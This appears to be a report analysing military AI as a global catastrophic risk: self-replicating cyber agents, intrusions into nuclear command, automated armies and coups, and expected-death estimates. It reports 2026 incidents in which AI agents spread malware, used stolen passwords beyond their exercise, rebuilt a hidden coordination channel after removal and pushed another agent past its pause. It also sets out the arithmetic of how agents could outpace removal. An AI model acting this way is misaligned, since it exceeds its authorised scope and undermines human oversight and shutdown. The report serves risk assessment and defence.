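Every target had one easily exploited flaw and no further defences. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less frightening results on a network with even moderate monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the group that ran the experiment, thinks the world is quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

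A simple calculation shows what their disagreement turns on. Suppose each copy of an agent attacks *k* computers before someone removes it, and each attack produces a new copy with probability *s*. Then

new copies made by each copy = *k* × *s*

The agent spreads only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. At the experiment's 33 per cent success rate, each copy needs to attack just over three computers. If well-maintained computers defeated 999 attacks in 1,000, each copy would need to attack more than 1,000. At an hour per attack, each copy would have to go unnoticed for about six weeks. An agent could speed this up by looking for weak computers first, as one of Anthropic's models did when it scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company.

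Defenders can therefore stop an agent from spreading by removing copies faster than it makes new ones, even if they don't find every copy. But a few dormant copies could restart the spread later, so defenders might have to keep removing copies for years. In July OpenAI's security team rebuilt a damaged internal service without realising that agents were using it as their noticeboard. The agents had a new noticeboard within days. Dubber and Lazar add that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without prompt detection, so defenders would not reliably notice an AI model being moved out, despite its size.

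Hardware is a better obstacle. The most capable models need expensive chips, and the owners of those chips have good reason to notice when someone else is using them. Smaller models can run almost anywhere but are worse at hacking. This protection is weakening. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reports experiments in which cheap television boxes ran capable models. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a prototype worm, a program that spreads by itself, which uses AI to learn as it goes. The researchers who built it hope it will help people prepare defences.

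Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, offer a useful scale for these cases. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain, which fits all the accidents of 2026. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A self-copying military agent would probably belong in this category. "Strict" loss of control covers only permanent disasters such as human extinction, and the argument about cyber agents gives no reason to expect one.

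### From a blackout to a million deaths

Losing electricity for a few days kills few of the people affected. In February 2021, a winter storm left about 10 million people in Texas without power, many of them for days in freezing weather. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm. At that rate, a blackout would have to affect about 40 billion people to kill a million.

How long an outage lasts matters more than how many people it affects. If 100 million people lost power and died at the same daily rate as in Texas, a million deaths would take more than four years. But the rate would rise steeply once hospitals ran out of fuel, treated water stopped flowing and food deliveries failed. Nobody knows how steeply, because no modern country has lost all these services at once for months. A cyberattack could plausibly kill a million people only if it disabled several services across more than one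 region and prevented repairs for weeks or months.

Past cyberattacks have fallen far short of a global catastrophe. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. In 2017, two self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage worldwide. That is about one seven-hundredth of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Ćirković consider enough for a global catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar point out that neither program could adapt, so an intelligent one might do much more damage. However, engineers could still disconnect substations and run them without computers.

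The most useful defences that Dubber and Lazar propose are old-fashioned: dividing networks so that an intruder in the water system cannot reach the power system, keeping manual controls that work when the computers do not, and storing important records on paper. Much of this has been in security guidance for years, but many operators have not done it because it costs money. If they did, even an agent that nobody could fully remove would mostly be an expensive nuisance. The worst case is an attack that physically destroys large equipment, because some of it can take more than a year to replace.

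War would remove much of this protection. If bombs are falling on the same power stations, repair crews may be unable to work and other countries may be unable to send spare parts. Cyber agents could then add to a death toll already in the millions. A government would probably be using them deliberately, so this could happen without anyone losing control of them. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also worry more about people using AI agents to attack than about agents getting out of control, although they have criminals in mind. A military cyber agent is therefore unlikely to cause a global catastrophe directly in peacetime, but could more plausibly contribute to one in a major war.

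### Intrusions into nuclear command

A cyber agent could contribute far more by interfering with nuclear forces. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* separates nuclear command, the president's exercise of authority, from the systems that inform the president and carry the orders. A hacker cannot exercise that authority but might corrupt the warning data or block a message. Adding AI to these systems gives hackers more to attack. The Federation of American Scientists lists exploitable software flaws among the hazards, and War on the Rocks warns that adversaries could use such flaws to compromise the systems' integrity. The US State Department took the problem seriously enough to sponsor the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023).

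An intrusion can be dangerous even if it damages nothing. Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one sends an agent into a satellite network that carries the other's orders to both its conventional forces and its nuclear-armed submarines. When the victim's engineers discover the agent, they cannot tell whether it is there to spy, to disrupt conventional operations or to prevent nuclear retaliation, because all three begin with the same kind of access. Their leaders may conclude that they are about to lose the ability to order a nuclear strike, and so feel the same pressure to launch early as a government whose missiles are exposed.

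Human hackers can cause this misunderstanding too, and states have spied on each other's military networks for decades without starting a nuclear war. An autonomous agent makes it more likely, partly because the agent may enter a nuclear system that nobody told it to attack. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published malicious software in what it took to be an exercise, and a security company it had never heard of installed it. The model then used passwords stolen from that company to go further. A military agent that likewise used every password that helped it could cross from a supply network into a nuclear one without anyone having chosen to take that risk.

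The agent's owner may also be unable to explain the attack in time. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on the 16th, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until the 20th. In a crisis, a government accused of attacking its rival's nuclear command might sincerely deny it, then discover days later that its own agent was responsible.

The most sensitive nuclear networks have few or no connections to the internet, which makes a successful attack much harder. Some are also very old. Until 2019, part of the American system stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. Modern replacements will be faster and easier to maintain, but engineers must make sure they are not easier for attackers to reach. Governments could reduce the risk of misunderstanding more cheaply by putting nuclear and conventional orders on separate networks, and by forbidding autonomous agents to operate near a rival's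 nuclear systems. Someone assessing an offensive cyber agent should ask whether its limits are only written instructions, since several of the agents in 2026 went beyond what their testers had intended.

### Armies that cannot refuse

Software alone would not be enough to make a military lose control of a physical force today, because people carry out most orders. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that automation could remove this protection. An army breaks large orders into small ones, so an order to take an island becomes thousands of orders to steer ships, prepare landing craft and fire at particular targets. Soldiers generally have to obey, but they have some room to question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly illegal.

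Troops' ability to refuse orders or carry them out slowly has sometimes decided a country's future. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its members refused, and the coup collapsed after three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly were slow to act, and legislators were able to meet and vote against him.

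A machine built for perfect obedience would do neither. Torges thinks the danger grows as fewer people and systems control a decisive share of the force, and is greatest when one person commands a fully automated army. Three threats could then arise from this concentration of control: an outsider could hack the system at the top, an insider could use the army to seize power, or an AI commander could make a disastrous mistake or pursue aims of its own.

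A coup plotter would have much better odds with one obedient AI system than with many human units. Suppose a coup succeeds only if ten units obey, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. If the units decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent. If one obedient AI system controls the equivalent of all ten, the chance is close to 100 per cent. Real units do not decide independently, since soldiers watch what others do and often all obey or all refuse. Even so, the plotter has to worry that human units will refuse, and that worry may prevent the attempt.

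There is little evidence about AI commanders with aims of their own, because nobody has built one. The Hugging Face incident is a small example of how a bad order might spread between machines. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

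People's willingness to refuse orders is a weaker safeguard than Torges sometimes implies. He writes that no single illegal order can cause catastrophe in today's militaries, but soldiers have carried out many massacres on orders, and an American president can already order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Machines could even be an improvement if their makers designed them to refuse orders that frightened or angry soldiers would follow, but the people who buy the machines may not want that.

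### Three safeguards and one reluctant commander

Torges takes his proposals from nuclear command, where a few people have long controlled overwhelming force.

*Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptographic codes can show who sent an order, and strong security can protect the systems that carry it. *Containment* limits how much of the force any one commander or system can direct, so that a single failure affects only part of it. Containment also requires variety, because if every drone in an air force ran the same software, one flaw could let an intruder into all of them, even if they had separate commanders. *Soundness of command* means checking the order itself, which could involve requiring more than one person to approve it or having the machines refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

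None of these protects equally well against everyone.

| Safeguard | Outside intruder | Plotter at the top | Misaligned AI commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Strong, because forged orders fail | None, because the orders are genuine | Partial, because it could still misuse genuine orders |
| Containment | Strong, if systems do not share the same flaw | Weak, unless the limits also bind the leader | Strong, if other systems do not share its fault |
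| Soundness of command | Partial, if a second person notices something odd | Strong, if the plotter cannot switch it off | Partial, if the check is independent of the AI |

A commander has good reason to want integrity and containment, because they stop other people from taking over the force. Soundness restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to it, so Torges expects armed forces to neglect soundness. Nuclear history supports him, since the locks and two-person rules on American nuclear weapons restrain the crews but not the president.

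Commanders also have good reasons to resist requirements for a second approval or for machines that refuse illegal orders. A second approval takes time, and an enemy might kill the person who has to give it. A machine that refuses illegal orders has to recognise them, and an enemy could trick it by making a headquarters look like a hospital. Giving machines more freedom to refuse could also make a misaligned one harder to control. These objections are strongest in battle against a foreign army and much weaker when a force is about to move against its own parliament. A legislature could therefore require a second approval for any use of autonomous weapons inside the country and leave battlefield orders alone. It would be wise to do so before the army buys the weapons, while the legislature still controls the money.

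A record of what the AI did can help investigators afterwards, but it can't replace other safeguards. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Agentic Database and Military Command* argues that tracing a system's output to its source is not enough to hold anyone accountable for the use of force. After a successful coup, there may also be nobody left to carry out an investigation.

### How close armed forces are to this

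No army is close to full automation. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the basic theory of command has hardly changed since the 1960s and still centres on one human commander. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, August 2026) still discusses how the US Army should build teams of people and machines. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes AI that gives recommendations throughout the chain of command while people formally keep control. Most of the millions of attack drones in Ukraine need a pilot each.

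Automation has started at the bottom of the chain of command. The US Air Force is developing a "loyal wingman" arrangement, in which the pilot of one aircraft directs a handful of autonomous ones. Those aircraft would once have had their own pilots, who could have refused orders. Torges expects that the next stage will be a lead drone that takes a general instruction, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and works out the orders for the rest of a swarm.

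Sceptics doubt that military automation will go much further. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) argues that war requires commanders to reason towards the best explanation of incomplete evidence, while machine learning only generalises from past examples, and that more data cannot close this gap. This argument looks weaker now that AI agents have become much better at open-ended planning. It also leaves out part of the danger, because a plotter needs only machines that will surround a building when told to, even if no AI can do a general's job.

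AI Frontiers objects that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand important decisions to other people or machines. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. This is a good reason to doubt that such a leader would let an AI choose when to go to war. But an automated army would leave that choice with the leader and remove the generals who might object, so a dictator could find it more attractive.

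A coup would not usually be a global catastrophe. Most coups kill few people, and even a very bloody one might kill people in only one country. A coup could lead to a global catastrophe if the new rulers started a major war, or if rival factions fought over a nuclear arsenal. Definitions that count lost value as well as lost lives might also include a permanent dictatorship in a very powerful state. An AI commander could directly cause a global catastrophe by turning a superpower's forces on people in several regions, but it would need an army far more automated than any that exists.

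The condition for a coup could be met much earlier than the condition for a war between machines, because a plotter may need only enough force to hold a few buildings in the capital. The danger is therefore better measured by how many people would have to cooperate to use the machines stationed near the government against it than by the total number of robots in the army. Today's small attack drones need about one pilot each. One pilot can control several loyal wingman aircraft, and one person could control an entire swarm that follows a lead drone.

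## Estimating how much an application adds to the risk

A chatbot that writes intelligence reports, a program that hunts submarines and a cyber agent could each make nuclear war more likely, but knowing that does not show which of them matters most. Words such as "serious" do not help much, because people interpret them differently. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from 1961. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a 30 per cent chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly assumed that the odds were good. A numerical estimate can be just as wrong, but other people can see what went into it and change the parts they disagree with.

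### The formula

For an application that contributes to a catastrophe from another source,

added risk = (*P*<sub>with</sub> − *P*<sub>without</sub>) × *C*

Here *P*<sub>with</sub> is the probability of a triggering event in a given period if the armed forces use the application, and *P*<sub>without</sub> is the probability if they don't. *C* is the probability that the event becomes a global catastrophe. The triggering event could be a clash at sea, a false alarm that officers believe, or the first use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying the added risk by the number of deaths in the catastrophe gives the expected extra deaths.

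Suppose a chatbot used for intelligence reports raises the chance of an armed clash between two nuclear powers from 2 to 2.2 per cent a year, and one such clash in 50 becomes a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. The added risk of nuclear war is 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.00004, or one in 25,000 a year, and the expected toll is 4,000 deaths a year. This toll is an average, because the chatbot would cause no deaths in nearly every year but adds a very small chance of 100 million.

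The formula assumes that the application leaves *C* unchanged, which is sometimes false. A fleet of autonomous drones might make a clash harder to stop without making one more likely, so that three clashes in 100 become nuclear wars instead of two. The formula would then give zero, so the assessor has to calculate the whole product with and without the application and subtract: 0.02 × 0.03 − 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The drones would add a risk of one in 5,000 a year, five times as much as the chatbot adds.

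### How likely is nuclear war?

Nobody can calculate the chance of a large nuclear war from past cases, because there have been none, so researchers usually ask well-informed people to estimate it. Williams and colleagues ran the largest such survey in 2024, with 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The typical participant spent nine hours on the project's two questionnaires. In addition, 401 members of the American public answered a shorter version.

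| Group | Median forecast by 2045 | Middle half of the answers | Median as a yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5 per cent | 1 to 18.5 per cent | About 0.24 per cent |
| Superforecasters | 1 per cent | 0.15 to 2.3 per cent | About 0.05 per cent |
| The public | 10 per cent | 1 to 35 per cent | About 0.5 per cent |

The last column assumes that the risk is the same every year. If *P* is the forecast for a period of *n* years, here about 21, then

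yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

People with high estimates pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that killing 10 million people would probably take an extensive attack on large cities. Neither the superforecasters nor the experts are clearly more trustworthy. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about the next one to six months, which is weak evidence of their accuracy over two decades. The experts know the subject better, but very few came from eastern Europe or East Asia, and most worked in universities and think tanks rather than in government.

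Newer work has not narrowed the range. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar on a later article based on the same kind of survey, gives the same two medians. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study of how far skilled forecasters and experts agree, and treats their disagreement as a rough guide to the uncertainty. By that standard the 2024 survey is very uncertain, since a quarter of the experts said 1 per cent or less and another quarter said 18.5 per cent or more.

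Forecasters may also adjust too little for the size of the war. A 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, included a question about nuclear weapons killing at least 10 per cent of humanity. The superforecasters' median works out at 0.05 to 0.06 per cent a year, about the same as the 2024 figure for 10 million deaths. Taken literally, the two results imply that almost every nuclear war that killed 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million. Different people answered at different times, so they did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the comparison is a good reason not to rely on the second digit of any of these figures.

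Only one result in the 2024 survey comes close to an estimate of the risk added by military AI. Williams and colleagues asked about a policy under which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and suspend the use of high-risk models in it. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster thought 7 per cent. Given each group's own baseline, the reduction is roughly one chance in 2,000 a year for the experts and one in 30,000 for the superforecasters.

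These are informed opinions about a package of measures, and nobody has measured its effect. The policy also doesn't cover four nuclear states. Still, the answers suggest that specialists think AI in nuclear command is a substantial part of the problem. They were less worried about submarine tracking. The median participant would not have changed the forecast if missile submarines had become easier to detect.

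### How many people would die?

The death toll depends mostly on whether a nuclear war would cause a global famine. Burning cities produce soot. If enough of it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can block sunlight for years, cool the planet and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Scientists call the extreme version of this cooling nuclear winter.

In 2022, climate and food researchers modelled how wars of several sizes would affect crops and fisheries. The table compares three of these wars with the thresholds for a global catastrophe.

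| War | Killed directly | Starving by the end of the second year | Thresholds passed without famine | Thresholds passed only with famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 10 million deaths | One million deaths in several regions |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 10 million deaths | One million deaths in several regions; 10 and 25 per cent of humanity |
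| Russia, the United States and other major powers, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 10 million deaths; one million deaths in several regions | 10 and 25 per cent of humanity |

The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat only half of the grain now fed to livestock. If people ate all of that grain, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the second war. The death toll therefore depends on how governments behave as well as on the amount of soot.

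Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, reached a very different result for the smallest war. Working at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the soot would rise. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they placed five million tonnes of soot directly in the upper part of the weather layer, their climate model gave roughly the same cooling as earlier studies. The disagreement is therefore much more about the fires than about how the climate responds to soot.

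*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise traces the dispute to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. A third team simulated the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). According to ZME Science, the study found that suburban fires had little or no effect on the climate, while fires in dense city centres could cause three times the cooling that followed the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different targets.

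The Los Alamos result covers only a regional war with small weapons, so it does not refute the estimate of five billion deaths. Reisner told Eos that the climate effect of a nuclear exchange was still unresolved. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, did not resolve it either. Its committee ran no models of its own and did not link any particular war to a death toll. The committee found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the fires, soot, harvests and people's reactions, and that the largest gaps in knowledge are about fires and human behaviour.

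Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect nuclear war to cause severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in nuclear weapons seeming usable. That is a good reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence about how high soot rises. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

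One billion deaths is a reasonable middle assumption for a war between major powers. Someone who accepted the figure of 360 million direct deaths and gave the full famine estimate about a one-in-eight chance of being right would expect this toll.

### Four cases

The cases below assume a baseline chance of 0.5 per cent a year of a nuclear war that kills one billion people. The war is the triggering event, so *C* is 1. The expected toll before adding an application is five million deaths a year. The effects in the second column are also assumptions.

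| Application | Change in the baseline risk | Change in yearly probability | Change in expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A targeting tool used near a rival's nuclear forces | +10 per cent | +1 in 2,000 | +500,000 |
| A logistics tool | +0.01 per cent | +1 in 2 million | +500 |
| A missile-warning tool that prevents mistaken launches | −10 per cent | −1 in 2,000 | −500,000 |
| A missile-warning tool whose effect on its operators is unknown | −9 to +40 per cent | −1 in 2,200 to +1 in 500 | −450,000 to +2 million |

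The estimate for the targeting tool depends heavily on the assumed baseline and death toll. The baseline of 0.5 per cent matches the public's median, but it is twice the experts' and ten times the superforecasters'. Pairing it with a billion deaths is also pessimistic, because the survey counted every war that killed more than 10 million people. With the superforecasters' 0.05 per cent and a toll of 10 million, the same 10 per cent increase adds 500 expected deaths a year instead of 500,000.

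The estimate of 500 deaths a year for the logistics tool, which orders spare parts, reflects a rise in the yearly risk from 0.5 to only 0.50005 per cent. Nobody could detect such a small change or even be sure of its direction. The minimum size for a contributor is meant to exclude cases like this. If the minimum is an added risk of one in 100,000 a year, the targeting tool adds 50 times that amount and the logistics tool adds a twentieth of it.

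A warning tool that works can cut the total risk by 10 per cent only if mistaken launches cause at least a tenth of that risk. The 2024 survey gives some evidence that they do. The median expert put the chance that a state would detonate a nuclear weapon before 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack at 1.3 per cent, and the chance of a deliberate detonation at 1 per cent. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1 per cent for a mistaken detonation and 0.5 per cent for a deliberate one. Mistakes could therefore account for between about a sixth and more than half of the risk. One country's warning tool could address only part of that, so a 10 per cent cut is possible but optimistic.

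A missile-warning tool could lower or raise the risk, depending on how crews respond to it. Suppose the mistakes it could affect make up a tenth of the baseline risk. In the earlier example, crews who stayed sceptical acted on a tenth as many false alarms as before, while crews who trusted the software too much acted on five times as many. The first outcome cuts the total risk by 9 per cent and the second raises it by 40 per cent. The midpoint means little because the two outcomes may not be equally likely. The tool adds risk on average if the chance of excessive trust is more than about 18 per cent. Testing crews with staged alarms would therefore improve the estimate more than another survey about the chance of war.

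### Aguirre's argument about soldiers' lives

People often defend autonomous weapons on the ground that machines would die in place of soldiers. Aguirre replies that a small increase in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh all the lives saved. Let *D* be the number of soldiers who would die in a war without these weapons, *N* the number of people a nuclear war would kill, and *p* the chance that the first war leads to the second. If autonomous weapons save every soldier but raise that chance to *p*′, they cost more lives than they save when

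*p*′ − *p* > *D* / *N*

If *D* is 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, a one in 20,000 increase in the probability of nuclear war is enough to offset *D*. Aguirre assumed that *D* would be tens of thousands at most, which looks too low after the war in Ukraine. But even if *D* is 500,000, an increase of one in 2,000 would be enough.

Aguirre also estimates the total expected deaths and economic losses. He takes a 0.5 to 20 per cent chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, assumes such a war would kill one to seven billion people, and supposes that autonomous weapons raise the chance of war by a tenth. The low end is 0.005 × 0.1 × 1 billion = 500,000 deaths, which matches his figure. The high end is 140 million, which he rounds up to 150 million. His economic figures fit his inputs less well. A loss of one quadrillion dollars would give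 an expected cost of $0.5 trillion to $20 trillion, but he reports $0.1 trillion to $10 trillion. His totals cover decades. Spread over thirty years, his 500,000 deaths come to about 17,000 a year, whereas the figure for the targeting tool is 500,000 a year.

In a reply to the article, a critic estimated how many lives military automation could save. About 87,000 people a year were then dying in conflicts involving states, so preventing a quarter of those deaths would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. The critic accepted that a 10 per cent rise in the chance of nuclear war would still outweigh this benefit, but at the low end of Aguirre's range, such a rise would add 500,000 expected deaths, fewer than the number of lives saved.

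The break-even point depends on the inputs. The next table uses the critic's rate of lives saved over twenty years, about 435,000 in total.

| Chance of nuclear war over twenty years | Deaths in that war | Increase in the chance that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | One billion | About 0.9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | One billion | About 4 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 100 million | About 44 per cent |

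Aguirre's argument requires only a small increase in the top two rows, but a very large one in the bottom row. The argument is therefore strong for anyone who expects a war between major powers to kill a billion people, and much weaker for anyone who doubts the famine and shares the superforecasters' view of the odds.

Aguirre does not derive his 10 per cent from any data, and the chance of nuclear war might not rise at all. His best reason for expecting a rise is that two fleets of autonomous weapons could start a battle before anyone could stop it. Owners want their weapons to be predictable, but an enemy can easily exploit a predictable weapon, so armed forces will favour weapons that improvise and react fast. He also expects governments to use force more readily when it puts fewer bystanders at risk.

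The critic doubts that precise weapons make states much more willing to fight, because governments go to war mainly over national interests. An incident may also be less likely to escalate if the first losses are machines. The war in Ukraine is weak evidence on the risk. The two sides have used millions of attack drones without any nuclear use, but people steered most of the drones and only one side has nuclear weapons.

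The effect probably differs between weapons. Suppose half of the nuclear risk comes from conventional clashes that escalate. Weapons that affect only that half would have to increase it by 20 per cent to raise the total nuclear risk by 10 per cent. This is conceivable for armed drones that follow missile submarines, but very hard to believe for guns that protect ships from missiles.

By the same arithmetic, an autonomous weapon that made nuclear war even 1 per cent less likely, for example by protecting a vulnerable second-strike capability, would save far more people than its effect on soldiers' deaths suggests. Aguirre has shown that the effect on nuclear war deserves most of the attention, but he has not shown that this effect is harmful.

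### Common errors

Multiplying the chance of any nuclear war by five billion deaths assumes that every nuclear war would be the worst one. The five billion figure comes from a scenario with 4,400 nuclear explosions, which was not meant as a forecast of how many a war would involve. The National Academies assume that a country would use about half its stockpile, and their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads.

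An assessor can easily count one pathway twice by accident. Williams and colleagues asked experts about six policies, including regular fail-safe reviews, a crisis communications network and the one on AI. The median estimates for the separate policies add up to a 94 per cent cut in the risk, but the median estimate for all six together was 50 per cent. Several of the policies would prevent the same wars. Risks overlap in the same way. One mistaken launch might require both a chatbot's false report and a faulty warning, so an assessor cannot attribute the whole risk of that launch to each. The survey baseline may also include some AI risk already, because participants knew that armed forces were adopting AI and some cited new military technology. Adding the full effect of AI to that baseline would count that part again.

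An application that reduces risk can look dangerous if its risk isn't compared with that of the system it replaces. Suppose an AI warning system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a nuclear war. If the system it replaces had a one in 8,000 chance, the new one lowers the annual risk by one in 40,000.

The most common error is false precision. Nobody has measured how much any military AI system changes the chance of nuclear war, so the 500,000 deaths in the first case are no more reliable than the 10 per cent used to calculate them. Even if everyone accepted the 10 per cent, yearly baselines from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent and death tolls from 10 million to five billion would make the highest estimate 5,000 times the lowest. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the cost-effectiveness of policies, partly because the rarest and largest wars may account for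 much of the expected harm. It is more honest to give a range and state which assumption affects it most.

Comparisons between applications can be more reliable than estimates of the total risk each one adds. If two tools could contribute to the same war, the war's probability and death toll cancel out of the comparison. A tool that raises the risk of that war by 10 per cent adds a thousand times as many expected deaths as one that raises it by 0.01 per cent, regardless of which survey is right or how high the soot rises.

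## Whether to classify military AI as a whole

Legislators, charities and diplomats often deal with whole categories, so even after judging each application separately, they have to decide whether military AI as a whole belongs on a list of global catastrophic risks. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that reports on such risks, has come close to listing it as one, with an entry on "AI in military decision-making" in its 2026 report (Garcia, 2026).

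### The case for one label

Garcia's case rests on four problems. AI leaves commanders less time to catch an error, and machine learning is brittle in the unfamiliar situations wars produce. A state that sees a rival adopt military AI feels pressure to do the same, perhaps before testing it properly. States also keep their systems secret and lack common standards for assessing them, so each tends to assume the worst about the others.

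Rivalry and secrecy are the best reasons for classifying military AI as a whole, because neither is a property of any single system. Suppose the United States assesses 300 military AI tools one by one and finds each acceptable. China knows that its rival has adopted them but not what most of them are for, so it puts more of its missiles on alert. Assessors looking at one tool at a time would not have predicted this response.

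Software built for harmless uses can also easily be put to dangerous ones, especially over shared military networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed services, with AI organising and analysing the data. One of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. A planning tool bought for conventional war could therefore inform nuclear decisions without anyone changing its code.

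Small effects may also add up. In the earlier example, a logistics tool raised the yearly chance of nuclear war by one in 2 million, a twentieth of the minimum worth counting. Twenty such tools would reach the minimum. A thousand would add one in 2,000, as much as the targeting tool used near a rival's nuclear forces. An assessor who judged each tool separately would still dismiss them all.

A frightening label might also create political support for limits. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue that governments often accept restraints only after people recognise an extreme danger. Fear of nuclear war helped build support for arms control, and pressure from scientists and governments led to the 1972 convention against biological weapons. If the same happened with military AI, states might agree on limits before their armed forces came to depend on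 it, though Garcia thinks time is already running out.

### The case against

Much of military AI is too mundane to count as a global catastrophic risk. Maas and colleagues quote Michael Horowitz's forecast that most military algorithms would be used in "logistics and training rather than close to or on the battlefield". In the several years since that forecast, armed forces have used AI heavily for targeting and intelligence. But nobody has seriously suggested how most maintenance and training software could lead to a million deaths.

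Some uses may lower the risk. Better missile-warning software could prevent a mistaken launch if its operators stayed sceptical, and sonar that protects a country's missile submarines could make its leaders less anxious to fire early. Classifying all military AI as a catastrophic risk could delay both.

The most serious applications are also so serious because of nuclear weapons. Without these weapons, a chatbot's false report could still start a war, but the war would be much less likely to become a global catastrophe. The remaining dangers would be mass killing with autonomous weapons or a very long war on several continents, and these would probably reach only the lowest thresholds. It is hard to see how today's military AI could help to reach the Foundation's own threshold of 10 per cent of humanity except through nuclear war.

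Supporters of the label can reply that a technology that contributes to a catastrophe still counts as a risk. That is a good argument for including a particular warning system, but applied to all military AI it would also justify including radar, satellites and ordinary computers, which help states fight nuclear wars too. Listing nuclear weapons and military AI separately would also count many of the same deaths twice.

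The practical objection to classifying military AI as a whole is that the label doesn't show which applications to restrict. A defence minister who accepts the label still doesn't know whether to cancel the flight simulator, the attack drone or the warning software. Even people who discuss military AI as one subject narrow it when they propose rules. Fujimoto and Benz, for example, define arms control for military AI as limits on applications that pose "substantial risks" to public safety, deterrence and the balance of power, so someone must still judge which applications do.

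### Testing the replies

Small effects add up to a large one only if most of them are in the same direction. Suppose 550 of the 1,000 logistics tools each raise the yearly chance of nuclear war by one in 2 million, and the other 450 each lower it by the same amount. The total increase is then one in 20,000, which is a tenth of what it would be if all 1,000 raised the risk, but still five times the minimum. With an even split, it would be zero. Nobody knows the direction of the effect for most tools, let alone its size.

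Speed gives some reason to expect different military uses of AI to affect risk in the same direction. If software for supply, intelligence and planning all helps an army to act sooner, its rival has less time to respond in every crisis. Logistics had this effect in 1914, when governments feared that an enemy's railways would mobilise its army before their own was ready. But if speed is the problem, governments could address it directly, for example by agreeing to notify each other before large troop movements, without classifying every military use of AI, including flight simulators, as a catastrophic risk.

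Software can easily be moved from one military use to another, which is a better reason to monitor those transfers than to classify all military AI as a global catastrophic risk. Armies use similar trucks to carry bread and missiles, and arms inspectors concentrate on the missiles. However, outsiders cannot see when software is put to a new use, so a rival has some reason to be suspicious of all military AI, even if the owner does not.

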